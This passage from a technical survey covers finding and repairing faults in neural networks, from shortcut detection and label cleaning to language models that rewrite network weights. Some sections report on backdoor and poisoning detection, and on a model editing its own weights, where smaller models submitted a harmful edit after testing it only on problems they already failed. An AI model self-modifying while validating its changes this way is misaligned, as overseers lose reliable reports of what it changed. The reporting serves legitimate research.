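The repairs described so far apply to faults that someone has already found. Test accuracy may not reveal a fault, because test data usually come from the same source as the training data and contain the same shortcuts. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) describes a classifier trained to tell whether a small red square was dark or bright. In 98% of the images, the brightness of the background indicated the correct answer. The classifier was right on 97.5% of validation images with the same pattern, but on only 51.1% of a balanced test set, which is close to guessing.

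### Sorting heat maps to expose a shortcut

A heat map of the pixels that contributed to a decision can reveal a shortcut. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) computes this map by passing the output score backwards through the network. Each unit divides its score among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed. If a unit has a score of 10 and its two inputs contributed 6 and 2, they receive 7.5 and 2.5.

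Each heat map covers only one decision, and nobody can inspect a million of them. Spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) introduced, sorts them into groups:

1. Compute a heat map for every image of one class, and usually reduce its resolution.
2. Measure how similar the maps are, and link each one to its nearest neighbours.
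3. Use the eigenvectors of a matrix that describes these links to turn each map into a point, so that closely linked maps lie near each other. Then divide the points into clusters.
4. Look at images from each cluster and judge whether the highlighted pixels are a valid reason for the decision.

The name "Clever Hans" comes from a horse in Berlin that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to the questioner's body language. One "Clever Hans" classifier recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the photograph. *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* (2025) applied SpRAy to brain scans.

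In *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019), Anders, Weber and colleagues extended SpRAy to the thousand classes of ImageNet. They scored each class by how far apart its clusters were relative to the spread within them. A high score was a good indicator of a shortcut, but a low score did not rule one out. The classifier VGG16 partly relied on a watermark to recognise garbage trucks, and on mannequins' heads to recognise stoles. For swimming trunks, the most distinct cluster contained good pictures of trunks, and the shortcut, bare male torsos, appeared only in the third. A person therefore still has to decide which clusters reveal faults.

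Planted Trojans can be much easier to find than natural shortcuts. Anders and colleagues added a small grey patch to CIFAR-10 images in two ways and looked for outliers among the network's activations. When they put the patch on 10% of all images and relabelled those images "airplane", the outlier score separated patched from clean images perfectly. When they put it on 25% of the real airplanes, the score did no better than chance. A frog relabelled as an airplane stands out from the rest of the class more than a real airplane with a patch does.

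Delzer and Bender's re-test of SpRAy was less encouraging. They used nine versions of five datasets, most with 1,000 images and only ten in each of the smallest groups. SpRAy produced usable labels for five of the nine versions, after they had tuned it at length, already knowing what to look for. Automatic clustering almost never worked, so they drew the clusters by hand. In one set of faces, SpRAy assigned 30 unsmiling people to the group with a bold watermark, but only six of them belonged there.

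In two other datasets, SpRAy grouped the images by an unintended feature, tissue scans by a black bar and portraits by background colour. Delzer and Bender count these results as failures, but both features seem to have correlated with the class labels by chance, so SpRAy may have found real shortcuts that nobody had planted.

### Suppressing the shortcut or changing the data

Once the clusters show which images contain the artefact, Class Artifact Compensation (ClArC) can reduce its effect. Anders and colleagues train a linear classifier to separate a layer's activations for images with and without the artefact. Its weight vector, scaled to length one, gives the artefact's direction $v$. The projective version, P-ClArC, then replaces each activation $x$ with

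$$x' = x - v\,v^\top(x - z),$$

where $z$ is the average activation for clean images. If $v = (1,0)$ and clean images average 1 in that direction, the activation $(5,3)$ becomes $(1,3)$.

P-ClArC inserts this step as an extra layer. If the next operation multiplies by a matrix $W$ and adds an offset $b$, the engineer can build the step into the weights instead:

$$W' = W - (Wv)\,v^\top, \qquad b' = b + (Wv)(v^\top z).$$

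This is another rank-one edit, but it applies to every image of every class. If a valid feature shares part of the direction $v$, the classifier loses that part of the feature too. This may be why P-ClArC lowered the classifier's accuracy so much in Yang, Akhtar and colleagues' test on planted shortcuts.

The augmentative version, A-ClArC, adds the artefact to images of all classes and continues training, so that the artefact no longer predicts any one class. When Anders and colleagues pasted artefacts into ImageNet pictures, this clearly helped for a jigsaw pattern and Chinese characters on cartons, but hardly at all for the garbage-truck watermark. The gains were larger when they added the direction $v$ to the activations of a layer. But they also used $v$ to create the test cases, so those results show only that the network ignores $v$. In a separate check with heat maps, the mannequin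 heads lost importance, but a coloured pattern on ocarinas kept part of its influence.

Delzer and Bender compared P-ClArC with two methods that change the training data. Deep feature reweighting (DFR) retrains the last layer on a small set with equal numbers of examples from each group. Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) alters each image just enough to change the classifier's prediction and shows the result to a teacher. If the teacher decides the true class has not changed, the altered image joins the training data with its original label. The table gives the average accuracy over the groups. The first four datasets have planted or strengthened shortcuts, and the last, a set of medical images, has one that occurs naturally.

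| Dataset | Uncorrected | P-ClArC | DFR | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red squares | 51.1% | 78.6% | 52.1% | 94.5% |
| Smiling faces | 51.3% | 65.9% | 57.5% | 79.6% |
| Blond hair | 72.7% | 74.4% | 73.1% | 79.1% |
| Tissue scans, one-sided shortcut | 75.4% | 81.5% | 81.8% | 75.4% |
| Follicles | 72.5% | 76.6% | 82.7% | 83.9% |

CFKD usually did best, which suggests that adding good counterexamples often works better than suppressing a direction. But its teacher was a network trained on balanced data, used in place of a human expert who would have to judge thousands of images. P-ClArC and DFR relied on correct group labels, which are also rarely available. DFR had only eight images per group in most tests but 93 in the follicle test, where it did much better.

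### Tracing a failure to training examples

SpRAy identifies the feature behind a fault. Influence functions, which Koh and Liang applied to neural networks in 2017, estimate which training examples caused it. They predict what would happen if one example counted slightly more during training. Let $\theta$ be the trained weights, $L(z,\theta)$ the error on training example $z$, and $f(\theta)$ the quantity of interest, such as the error on a test case. As Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, write it, the influence of $z$ is

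$$I_f(z) = -\nabla f(\theta)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\theta),$$

where $\nabla$ denotes a gradient and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training error. The product $-H^{-1}\nabla L$ estimates how the weights would move, and $\nabla f$ converts that movement into a change in $f$.

Suppose a model has a single weight $\theta$, which it outputs for every input. The training labels are 1, 1, 1 and 5, but the 5 should be a 1. With the error $\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta - y)^2$, training sets $\theta$ to the average label, 2, and $H = 1$. For a test case whose correct answer is 1, the error is 0.5 and its gradient is 1. The wrong label has gradient $2 - 5 = -3$, so its influence is $+3$. Each correct label has influence $-1$. The formula therefore identifies the wrong label as the one that raises the test error.

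Removing one of four examples lowers its weight from a quarter to zero, so the formula predicts that the error will fall by 0.75. It actually falls by 0.5, because the error cannot go below zero. The prediction has the right sign but is too large, since the formula is exact only for very small changes in weight.

In a large network, $H$ has as many rows and columns as there are weights, so researchers have to approximate it. Checking the scores by retraining also takes a lot of computation. It took about 5,700 GPU-hours in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), which used influence functions to study how language models learn grammar. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that any one kind of attribution may give an incomplete view of the data's influence, and that someone could choose whichever method supports the claim they want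 to make.

### Finding wrong labels

Confident learning, a method by Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, finds likely label errors without starting from a particular failure. The engineer splits the data into parts and predicts the labels in each part with a model trained on the others, so that no model has memorised the labels it is used to check. The threshold for each class is the average probability that the models give that class on examples labelled with it. An example is suspect if the probability of a class other than its label reaches that class's threshold.

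Suppose the average, which serves as the threshold, is 0.8 for "cat" and 0.6 for "dog". A picture labelled "cat" with a dog probability of 0.7 is suspect because 0.7 is above the dog threshold, but a picture labelled "dog" with a cat probability of 0.7 is not, because 0.7 is below the cat threshold. The separate thresholds allow for a model that is generally more confident about cats. Counting the suspect pictures for each pair of classes also shows which labels people confuse most often.

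This works for scattered mistakes, but if the same wrong rule produced all the labels of a certain kind, the models learn the rule and agree with the labels, so nothing looks suspect. An engineer can detect this only by comparing the labels with something independent of them, such as new human judgements.

### Erasing harmful examples or correcting them

Tanno, Pradier and colleagues (2022), in *Repairing Neural Networks by Leaving the Right Past Behind*, combined diagnosis and repair. They first train the model briefly on the cases it got wrong, $F$, which moves its weights from $\hat\theta$ to $\hat\theta_{+F}$. Then they score every training example by how much less probable its label has become:

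$$r(z) = \log p(z \mid \hat\theta) - \log p(z \mid \hat\theta_{+F}).$$

A positive score means the example conflicts with the correct answers. In the one-weight model, training on the failed test case might move $\theta$ from 2 to 1.5. The three correct labels then fit better and the 5 fits worse, so only the 5 has a positive score. A single gradient step, rescaled by an approximation to $H^{-1}$, gives the ordinary influence function. Tanno and colleagues instead take many steps and penalize changes to the weights that matter most to the model's existing predictions.

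To repair the model, they reverse the process. Gradient steps make the harmful examples $C$ less probable while the same penalty holds the other behaviour in place:

$$\max_\theta\ -\log p(C \mid \theta) - \frac{N}{2}(\theta-\hat\theta)^\top \hat F\,(\theta-\hat\theta).$$

Here $N$ is the number of training examples and $\hat F$ measures how sensitive the predictions are to each weight.

The researchers tested the method on 3,000 handwritten digits from MNIST and on CIFAR-10, after swapping some labels between similar classes, such as 1 and 7 or cat and dog. They used half of the misclassified test images to find the causes and the other half to check whether the repair generalized. The method found the swapped labels faster than earlier influence functions. On MNIST, removing about 1,000 high-scoring digits corrected more failures than removing exactly the mislabelled ones, so some correctly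 labelled digits must have been harmful too.

Another experiment showed that damaged data aren't necessarily harmful. Tanno and colleagues added random noise to 30% of the images in four classes. The method selected few of the noisy images and mostly picked others, many of them ambiguous, such as badly written digits. Removing the selected images corrected the most failures. An engineer cleaning the data by eye would probably have removed the noisy images instead, but removing all of them corrected few failures.

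On CIFAR-10, erasing the top 15% of examples from the weights gave a best accuracy on the failures five points higher than an earlier deletion method did. On the other images, the earlier method was better by less than a point. The reference for the best achievable result was ordinary fine-tuning on the remaining data, which is also simpler if those data are still available.

*Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar reversal to language models. The researchers train the model slightly towards a text it generated and slightly away from it, then measure how its error on each training example changes. This can trace a writing style, as well as a fact, back to training examples.

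Deleting a harmful example also deletes whatever was useful in it. A photograph of a dog labelled "cat" still shows what dogs look like. In *Retaining Beneficial Information from Detrimental Data for Neural Network Repair*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) therefore try to separate out and keep the useful information in such examples.

Luo and colleagues provide the best recent evidence that correcting examples can work better than removing them. They studied how four language models with one to seven billion parameters learn to say that a question has no known answer. For each model, they used influence functions to rank the fine-tuning examples and selected the 2.5% at each end of the ranking. In one harmful example, the question was whether two pieces of music were similar "or not something you know", and the answer given was a bluff.

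They then retrained each model from the same starting point, with the data in the same order. Deleting the selected examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Keeping the questions but replacing the answers with admissions of ignorance made the models admit ignorance more often, and replacing them with confident answers made the models admit it less often. Rewriting any examples this way should have some effect, but rewriting random ones had much less effect than rewriting the selected ones. The influence scores were therefore useful for choosing which examples to rewrite, although they did not predict the effect of deleting them.

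The same reasoning favours correcting Whisper's faulty pseudo-labels over filtering them out.

### A synthesiser with its fault in the labels

*PAWP-TTS* (Paudel, 2026) describes an English and Nepali speech synthesiser with only 1.49 million parameters. Hand-written rules and a dictionary convert text to phonemes, the basic sounds of a language, and the network turns these into audio. Paudel tried to correct the synthesiser's pronunciation with rank-one edits. The key was the average input for the faulty sound, and the statistics $C$ came from all other sounds. Paudel chose an output direction and found the size of the change by trial on validation data, rather than solving for a target value.

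The first target was a Nepali "b" that came out as "w". An edit to a layer shared by both languages reduced the confusion but raised the overall phoneme error rate by more than a percentage point in each language. Paudel then examined the 72 errors and found that 65 (90.3%) came from outdated labels. The rules had changed so that the letter *va* stood for "b", but the training labels still used "w".

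The edit had targeted a fault that lay in the labels. Paudel rebuilt the labels for 136,807 recordings, retrained the speech recogniser that measures the length of each sound, and trained the synthesiser for 10,000 more steps. The confusion in words with *va* fell from 65 of 118 cases to none. The recogniser, the durations and the amount of training changed along with the labels, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the labels. Paudel still considers the count of "b" and "w" errors robust. But if the count comes from the retrained recogniser, as the phoneme error rate does, part of the drop may be due to the recogniser having learned to write "b" for the same sound.

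The next edit targeted a real fault in the synthesiser, which made pauses between words about 62 milliseconds long instead of 104. One layer with 96 weights sets the duration of each sound. A rank-one edit to this layer lengthened pauses by 1.001 frames of 10 milliseconds and phonemes by 0.037 frames. The edit was highly selective, since it lengthened pauses 27 times as much as phonemes. It also gave a lower Nepali phoneme error rate than gradient fine-tuning of the same 96 weights (4.93% compared with 5.55%), but a random edit of the same size to those weights gave a still lower rate of 4.84%.

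Every kind of sound had been too short, by 7.3% on average, so the random edit helped by making everything slightly longer. Paudel attributes the shortfall to training on the logarithm of the duration. A model that averages logarithms predicts the geometric mean, which is lower than the ordinary mean. For sounds lasting 4 and 9 frames, for example, it predicts 6 instead of 6.5.

Raising the layer's bias, a single number, by 0.10 lengthened every sound by about a tenth of a frame. The Nepali error rate fell significantly, from 4.744% to 4.513%, and the English error rate did not change significantly. The gain is small, and the unedited model's score varied by up to 0.29 points between rounds of measurement, so only comparisons within a round are meaningful.

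A third edit was meant to restore a Nepali "n" pronounced with the tongue curled back, which the recogniser identified as an ordinary "n". The edit had no effect. When Paudel ran the recogniser on human recordings, it also identified the sound as an ordinary "n" in 56 of 62 cases. Either Nepali speakers mostly use the ordinary sound or the recogniser can't distinguish the two, and only native listeners could determine which.

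These experiments come from a single author, who ran no listening tests and did not correct the significance tests for the number of comparisons. An AI agent proposed edits and ran the experiments, and other AI agents audited them. The audit led Paudel to discover the outdated labels, add the test of the bias and check the nasal sound on human recordings. The results are weak evidence about how well editing works in speech synthesis, but they clearly show how an edit can appear successful without addressing the cause of a fault.

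### An order of work

Each of Paudel's edits suggests a check that an engineer should make before or alongside an edit:

1. Verify the labels. Compare the failing cases with the current labelling rules, and run the same test on human recordings or answers. If people "fail" it too, the test or the expected answer is probably wrong.
2. Test simple global causes. A constant bias, a badly set threshold or a mismatch in input format can look like many separate faults, and correcting it may take a single number.
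3. Edit against matched controls. Choose the layer and size on validation data, then compare the edit once, on untouched data, with a random edit of the same size in the same place and with fine-tuning of the same weights.

Comparing an edit with a random one matters most when the score is general, such as an overall error rate, because many small changes can improve it by accident. When the edit is meant to change a specific fact, a random edit will almost never produce the intended answer, so fine-tuning is the more demanding comparison.

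If the first check reveals bad labels, cleaning the data and retraining is usually better than editing the model. An edit corrects only one set of weights, and the next model trained on the same labels will learn the same errors. Retraining is practical for a network as small as PAWP-TTS, which fits on one graphics card. For a larger model, the engineer can fine-tune on the corrected data instead, which takes less computation, provided enough of the original data is still available to preserve the model's other behaviour.

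Editing the model is better than cleaning the data when the data are unavailable, or when they were correct at the time but one fact has since changed. It is also better when nearly every training image of a class contains the same shortcut, because removing those images would leave too few to learn from. In that case, the engineer can edit the classifier immediately and collect counterexamples for the next round of training.

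## Language models that diagnose a network and rewrite its weights

An engineer who follows that order of work still has to find the fault, choose where to edit and judge the result. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) used a general-purpose language model for these tasks. In what they call weight-space programming, the model inspects a network, works out what its parts compute and writes new weights without gradient descent.

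MIT researchers published eight experiments on 2 November 2026, all with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In one, a network had to back up a simulated car before jumping a ramp, and it failed in all 256 episodes. Astra read the weights and changed 3.5% of them without running any code. The car then succeeded in all 1,024 test episodes. In *Weight-Space Programming*, Maier (2026) considers this measurement solid but notes that it covers one task and one edit.

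### Stopping a small model from looping

The best-known experiment used Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. On 93% of the problems in MATH-500, a mathematics test, the model repeated itself until it reached the limit of 32,768 tokens. Takehi and colleagues asked Astra to make Qwen better at mathematics without training it. Astra could use Python and could run Qwen on practice problems in up to 50 forward passes.

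The instructions already mentioned looping as a possible cause, according to ZhiW (2026), in *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"*. Astra confirmed this from Qwen's answers. It then wrote short pairs of texts, with and without repetition, and used them to find a direction $v$ in Qwen's activations that goes with looping. Finally, it subtracted multiples of $v$ from the output weights of 64 neurons in each of two MLPs, in layers 15 and 19. If $a$ holds the activations of an MLP's neurons and $c$ holds the multiples (zero for every neuron left alone), then

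$$W' = W - v\,c^\top, \qquad W'a = Wa - (c^\top a)\,v.$$

This is a rank-one edit to each layer. Whenever the chosen neurons are active, the layer now pushes the model away from the looping direction. Each neuron has 1,024 output weights, so the edit changed $2 \times 64 \times 1{,}024 = 131{,}072$ weights, or 0.016% of the model.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 7.9% | 48.1% |
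| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 13.8% | 67.1% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 21.0% | 62.3% |
| MATH-500 answers that reached the token limit | 93.0% | 33.1% |

Takehi and colleagues acknowledge that the edit removed an obstacle and did not teach Qwen any mathematics. On Gemma 3 270M, which rarely loops, Astra raised the score only from 6.8% to at most 7.7%. Even for Qwen, the result may depend on luck. Astra had one run for each budget of forward passes, and the run with 25 passes reached only 14.1% on MATH-500.

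The Qwen model ships with its long reasoning mode switched off. With that mode on, the unedited model scores 44–52% with the same token limit, according to Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026). A user could therefore have obtained most of the improvement by switching the mode on.

### Simpler ways to make the same repair

Other researchers soon matched the edit with ordinary methods. ZhiW shows that it is a special case of activation steering, with a fixed direction and a strength that depends on the current activations. Astra's least obvious choice was to build the direction from short invented texts, which worked substantially better than using Qwen's real answers. Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, used linear programming, a standard optimisation technique, to find the weight changes. This took two calculations of about a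 minute each, compared with about eight hours for Astra, and changed an eighth as many weights for the same result.

In *A Bias in Disguise*, Syed (2026) made the missing comparison with gradient descent. Training only the 140 to 139,750 weights with the largest gradients, on Qwen's own correct answers, took two to nine minutes on one graphics processor, and fifty training examples were enough.

| Version of Qwen, with long reasoning | MATH-500, limit of 32,768 tokens |
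|---|---|
| Astra's edit, as Syed reproduced it | 52.1% |
| Syed's edit | 45.6–45.7% |
| Astra's edit plus Syed's at half strength | 62.2% |

Astra's edit scored higher than Syed's at the full token limit, but with 4,096 tokens it scored only 6.7%, while Syed's scored 39.5%. The two edits therefore seem to help in different ways, which would explain why they work best together.

Syed also found that the trained edit works like a bias, which Qwen's design lacks. Some entries of Qwen's activations hardly change from one token to the next. If such an entry is always close to $m$, adding $\Delta w$ to the weights that multiply it adds roughly $m\,\Delta w$ to the layer's output, whatever the text. Adding three fixed vectors to the unedited model gave the same accuracy as an edit confined to those entries. A constant offset also explained the fault in Paudel's speech synthesiser that first seemed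 to need a rank-one edit.

### A session in which a model edits itself

Astra is far more capable than the model it repaired. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) tested whether the open model Qwen3.5-27B could repair itself. In each session, the model could run Python code on its own weights up to 200 times and request 20 forward passes, each of which could produce hundreds of answers. The software blocked gradients and optimisers.

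The main tool is a paired test, in which the edited and unedited versions answer the same $m$ problems with the same random seeds. If $d_i$ is the share of correct answers to problem $i$ with the edit minus the share without it, the estimated gain is

$$\hat\delta = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} d_i.$$

One session, with a limit of 4,096 tokens per answer, went as follows:

1. Starting diagnosis. The model received its graded answers to 256 practice problems. It had run out of tokens on 80.5% of them, but 96% of the answers it finished were correct. It concluded that its reasoning was sound and that it failed to stop.
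2. Reading hidden states. It compared its activations on finished and unfinished answers. The difference was clear in layer 56 of 64, so it weakened that direction there.
3. Paired tests. The late-layer edits did harm. In one test, the edit corrected one answer and spoiled six. The model dropped these edits and moved to layer 8.
4. A new edit. From 20 finished and 20 unfinished answers, it computed a direction $u$ of length one and removed 5% of it from what the layer writes, using $W' = W - 0.05\,u\,u^\top W$.
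5. Decision. Three paired tests of this edit corrected 4, 6 and 14 answers and spoiled 2, 5 and 4. The model submitted the edit.

Accuracy rose from 57.2% to 58.3%, a small but statistically significant gain, on 490 problems that no session had used, with eight answers each and a limit of 16,384 tokens. The model chose the layer, direction and strength of the edit, but Fan and colleagues had given it a ready-made function for this kind of edit. Kim and colleagues' simple edit against backdoors uses the same formula but removes the whole direction.

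The larger gains came from a second series of sessions. In these, the software tested each finished edit once on reserved practice problems, and the model then decided whether to submit it. The model withdrew its edit in five of the first eight sessions. Of the three edits it submitted, one raised accuracy on the 490 problems by 4.0 points, and the last raised it by 6.6 points, to 63.8%.

Each of the eight sessions started from the original weights, so the gains did not build on one another, although Fan and colleagues describe a model that keeps improving over the sessions. The three submitted edits came in order of increasing accuracy, which would happen by chance one time in six.

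The edit that gained 6.6 points raised only the time-step bias, by 0.5 in every linear-attention layer. These layers keep a running memory of the text, and the bias affects how quickly that memory fades. After the edit, fewer answers ran out of tokens. On one problem, the original model had repeated a single sentence 549 times and never answered. Unfinished answers count as wrong, so at least part of the gain comes from finishing within the token limit, as with Astra's edit. The experiments don't show that the model became better at mathematical reasoning.

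### Repairing a damaged copy

A natural fault may not be fixable by changing the weights, so Fan and colleagues also created one that could be. In a copy of the model, they overwrote eight rows of the MLP output matrix in layer 30 with random numbers 200 times as large as the usual spread of the weights. The damaged copy solved none of the test problems. They told the undamaged model only that some values in a copy of itself were corrupted, and let it inspect and run the copy.

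The language model first targeted the early layers, but its edits there failed. It then compared the largest weight in each output matrix with the typical one. The ratio was 1,397 in layer 30 and at most 162.3 in every other matrix. The language model capped the weights in that layer's output matrix and 19 others at 15 times the typical size.

Accuracy on unseen mathematics problems rose from 0% to 33.0%, compared with 58.5% for the undamaged model. Capping only the matrix in layer 30 would have raised it to 55.0%, so the precautionary changes to the other 19 lowered it by 22 percentage points. The repair also worked on images, although the model had tested it only on text. Across six image benchmarks, accuracy rose from 7.3% to 70.2%, which is 83% of the undamaged model's score. On ScreenSpot-v2, which tests whether a model can click the right element on a screen, accuracy rose from 0% to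 89%, compared with 93% for the undamaged model.

The repaired copy works because its new weights are no longer enormous, though they are unrelated to the originals. The repair also carried over to images because the huge values had disrupted every task. A simple script that looks for outliers can easily spot this kind of damage. Noise 60 times the usual spread barely affected accuracy in a preliminary test, so Fan and colleagues used only the most conspicuous of the three levels they tried. Subtler damage that still breaks a model would be a harder test of diagnosis.

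Smaller models from the same family failed at both tasks:

| Model | Editing itself | Accuracy on unseen problems | Repairing a damaged copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | No edit | – | No edit |
| 4B | Broke itself, then withdrew the edits | – | 0% → 0% |
| 9B | Submitted a harmful edit | 47.5% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| 27B, session described above | Submitted a useful edit | 57.2% → 58.3% | 0% → 33.0% |

The 4B and 9B models added random noise to their weights and guessed again when a test went badly. The 9B model tested its edit only on problems it already got wrong, so the tests could not reveal any loss in performance. Fan and colleagues conclude that the ability emerges with scale, but each smaller model had only one session per task. The 27B model also withdrew its edit in its one session with the same 16,384-token limit. The models clearly differed in method, but these results don't establish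 the size at which self-editing starts to work.

### How much a model understands by reading weights

The Qwen repairs depended on running the network. Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post*, objects that Takehi and colleagues present the repairs alongside experiments in which Astra saw only raw numbers. Doubts about those experiments don't undermine the repairs, but the repairs aren't evidence that a model can understand a network just by reading its weights.

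At the Alan Turing Institute, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues repeated some of the experiments (*Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, 2026). Astra again wrote working networks in a single reply, without tools. Its three networks for the game Breakout scored 514, 550 and 307, compared with 517 in the original experiment. Astra did just as well on mirrored and upside-down versions of the game, so it wasn't recalling a network from its training data.

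These networks are programs translated into weights. Two language models turned one of them back into Python code that chose the same move in all 49,189 game states tested. Astra did much worse when there was no obvious program to translate. Its networks for recognising handwritten digits averaged 50% accuracy. Comparing each image with the average image of each digit gave 82%, and a trained network of the same design reached 97%.

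Language models could also read weights, within limits. Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 named the game for all the trained networks they saw, but did no better than chance when the researchers shuffled the weights. However, the first layer of these networks connects directly to labelled squares of the game board. Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, showed that a few lines of code turn that layer into a heat map from which a person could guess most of the games. When Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three new games, Astra recovered the layout of the board but mostly missed the rules. For example, it described a game about hitting moles as one where the player collects a mole by stepping on it.

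Missing the rules matters for finding Trojans. Given two small language models as plain text, Astra picked the one poisoned during training in all 10 runs. When the poisoning happened in later fine-tuning, Astra was right in 7 of 10 runs, which could be chance. It never found the trigger or worked out what the trigger did, so an engineer could not use its answers to build the clean and corrupted pair needed for a repair.

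*Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (Ahmed, 2026) investigated where such answers come from. Claude Opus 5.5 received all the weights of small image classifiers, without tools or class names. Its local calculations were good. It worked out from the stored statistics of a barely trained network that training had lasted about three steps. It also found that the outputs of a CIFAR-10 classifier fall into two groups, which correspond to vehicles and animals.

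Ahmed then changed the order of the classes. The model still found the two groups but named the classes in the standard order, so it misidentified every pair of classes it interpreted. It also mistook a classifier of satellite photographs for one trained on animals, and called an output "frog" when the feature behind it responded most to trees. Ahmed concludes that the model combined local arithmetic with memories of familiar datasets and did not trace the computation through the network. Most of these results come from single runs, and Ahmed tested neither Astra nor editing.

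### Edits compared with fine-tuning

A fair comparison should give the language model and gradient descent the same information. In *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, Skianis and Likas (2026) gave both 16 examples of a task, such as finding a word's opposite or translating it into French. Four leading language models edited Qwen2.5-0.5B to do the task without examples in the prompt. The table shows average accuracy over six tasks for one of these editors and two alternatives, with the usual prompt format and a question-and-answer format the editor had not seen.

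| Method | Usual format | New format |
|---|---|---|
| Examples in the prompt, no edit | 89.3% | 89% |
| Edit by Claude Fable 5.1 | 88.5% | 13% |
| Rank-one fine-tuning | 88.2% | 48% |

With the usual format, no editor was reliably better or worse than fine-tuning in the runs it finished. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 90.4% in its finished runs but 80.5% across all its runs, which is below fine-tuning. The editors also already knew the tasks and wrote extra examples for themselves. When Astra could use only the 16 examples it was given, its accuracy fell to 81.0%, compared with 86.5–88.2% for the gradient methods.

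These edits have the advantage that people can often understand them. In a typical edit, the editor takes a few almost inactive MLP neurons and sets their input weights to detect the prompt format and their output weights to add the vector that the examples would have produced. In the lookup-table view, the editor is writing a key and its value directly. In 37 of 47 sparse edits, the part that Skianis and Likas could interpret was enough to preserve the accuracy. This structure also explains why the edits fail in the new format, where the neurons no longer detect the prompt.

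Telling the editor about four formats in advance raised average accuracy across them from 32% to 78%, but lowered accuracy on the original format from 93% to 84%. The edits also became much larger, with a median of 8.7 million changed weights, and lost much of their legibility.

### Image networks and sound

In vision, edits have done better than fine-tuning under tight restrictions. In *WeightCode*, Li, Cui and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 write a program that computes new weights for a network from its current weights and information about a task. To make an image classifier more robust to noise, the language model could use 64 labelled noisy images and 64 labelled clean ones, and could test eight versions of its program on separate images.

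One program measured how noise shifts the activations of a vision transformer. It then found neurons that were nearly idle on clean images and rewrote two in each of three blocks. When the activations move in the noise direction, the rewritten neurons switch on and subtract the shift, so they hardly affect clean images.

On an ImageNet classifier, four such programs for noisy or low-contrast images raised accuracy by 8.8 to 17.6 points, after subtracting any loss on clean images. They beat the best of eight fine-tuning methods, which had the same labelled images and the same limit on lost accuracy. Both conditions favour a method that uses outside knowledge and changes the network little, so the advantage may not last with more data. In a language task where the program installed a new command, training on sentences generated from the grammar did about as well as the program, at 99.6% compared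 with 99.8%.

A program can also be reused on other networks. Copying the changed weights to another vision transformer had almost no effect, because networks trained separately may learn similar functions but arrange them differently inside. When Li and colleagues ran the same ten programs on five other transformers, the programs took new measurements of each network and kept 83% to 110% of the original gain on average. An engineer with several versions of a classifier could repair them all without using the language model again.

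None of these studies edits a network that processes sound. The closest audio case is PAWP-TTS, a small synthesiser for which an AI agent proposed and ran rank-one edits. Whisper's repetition loops would be a good next test because they resemble Qwen's, software can count them, and Glazer and colleagues stopped most of them by replacing the output of one or two decoder layers.
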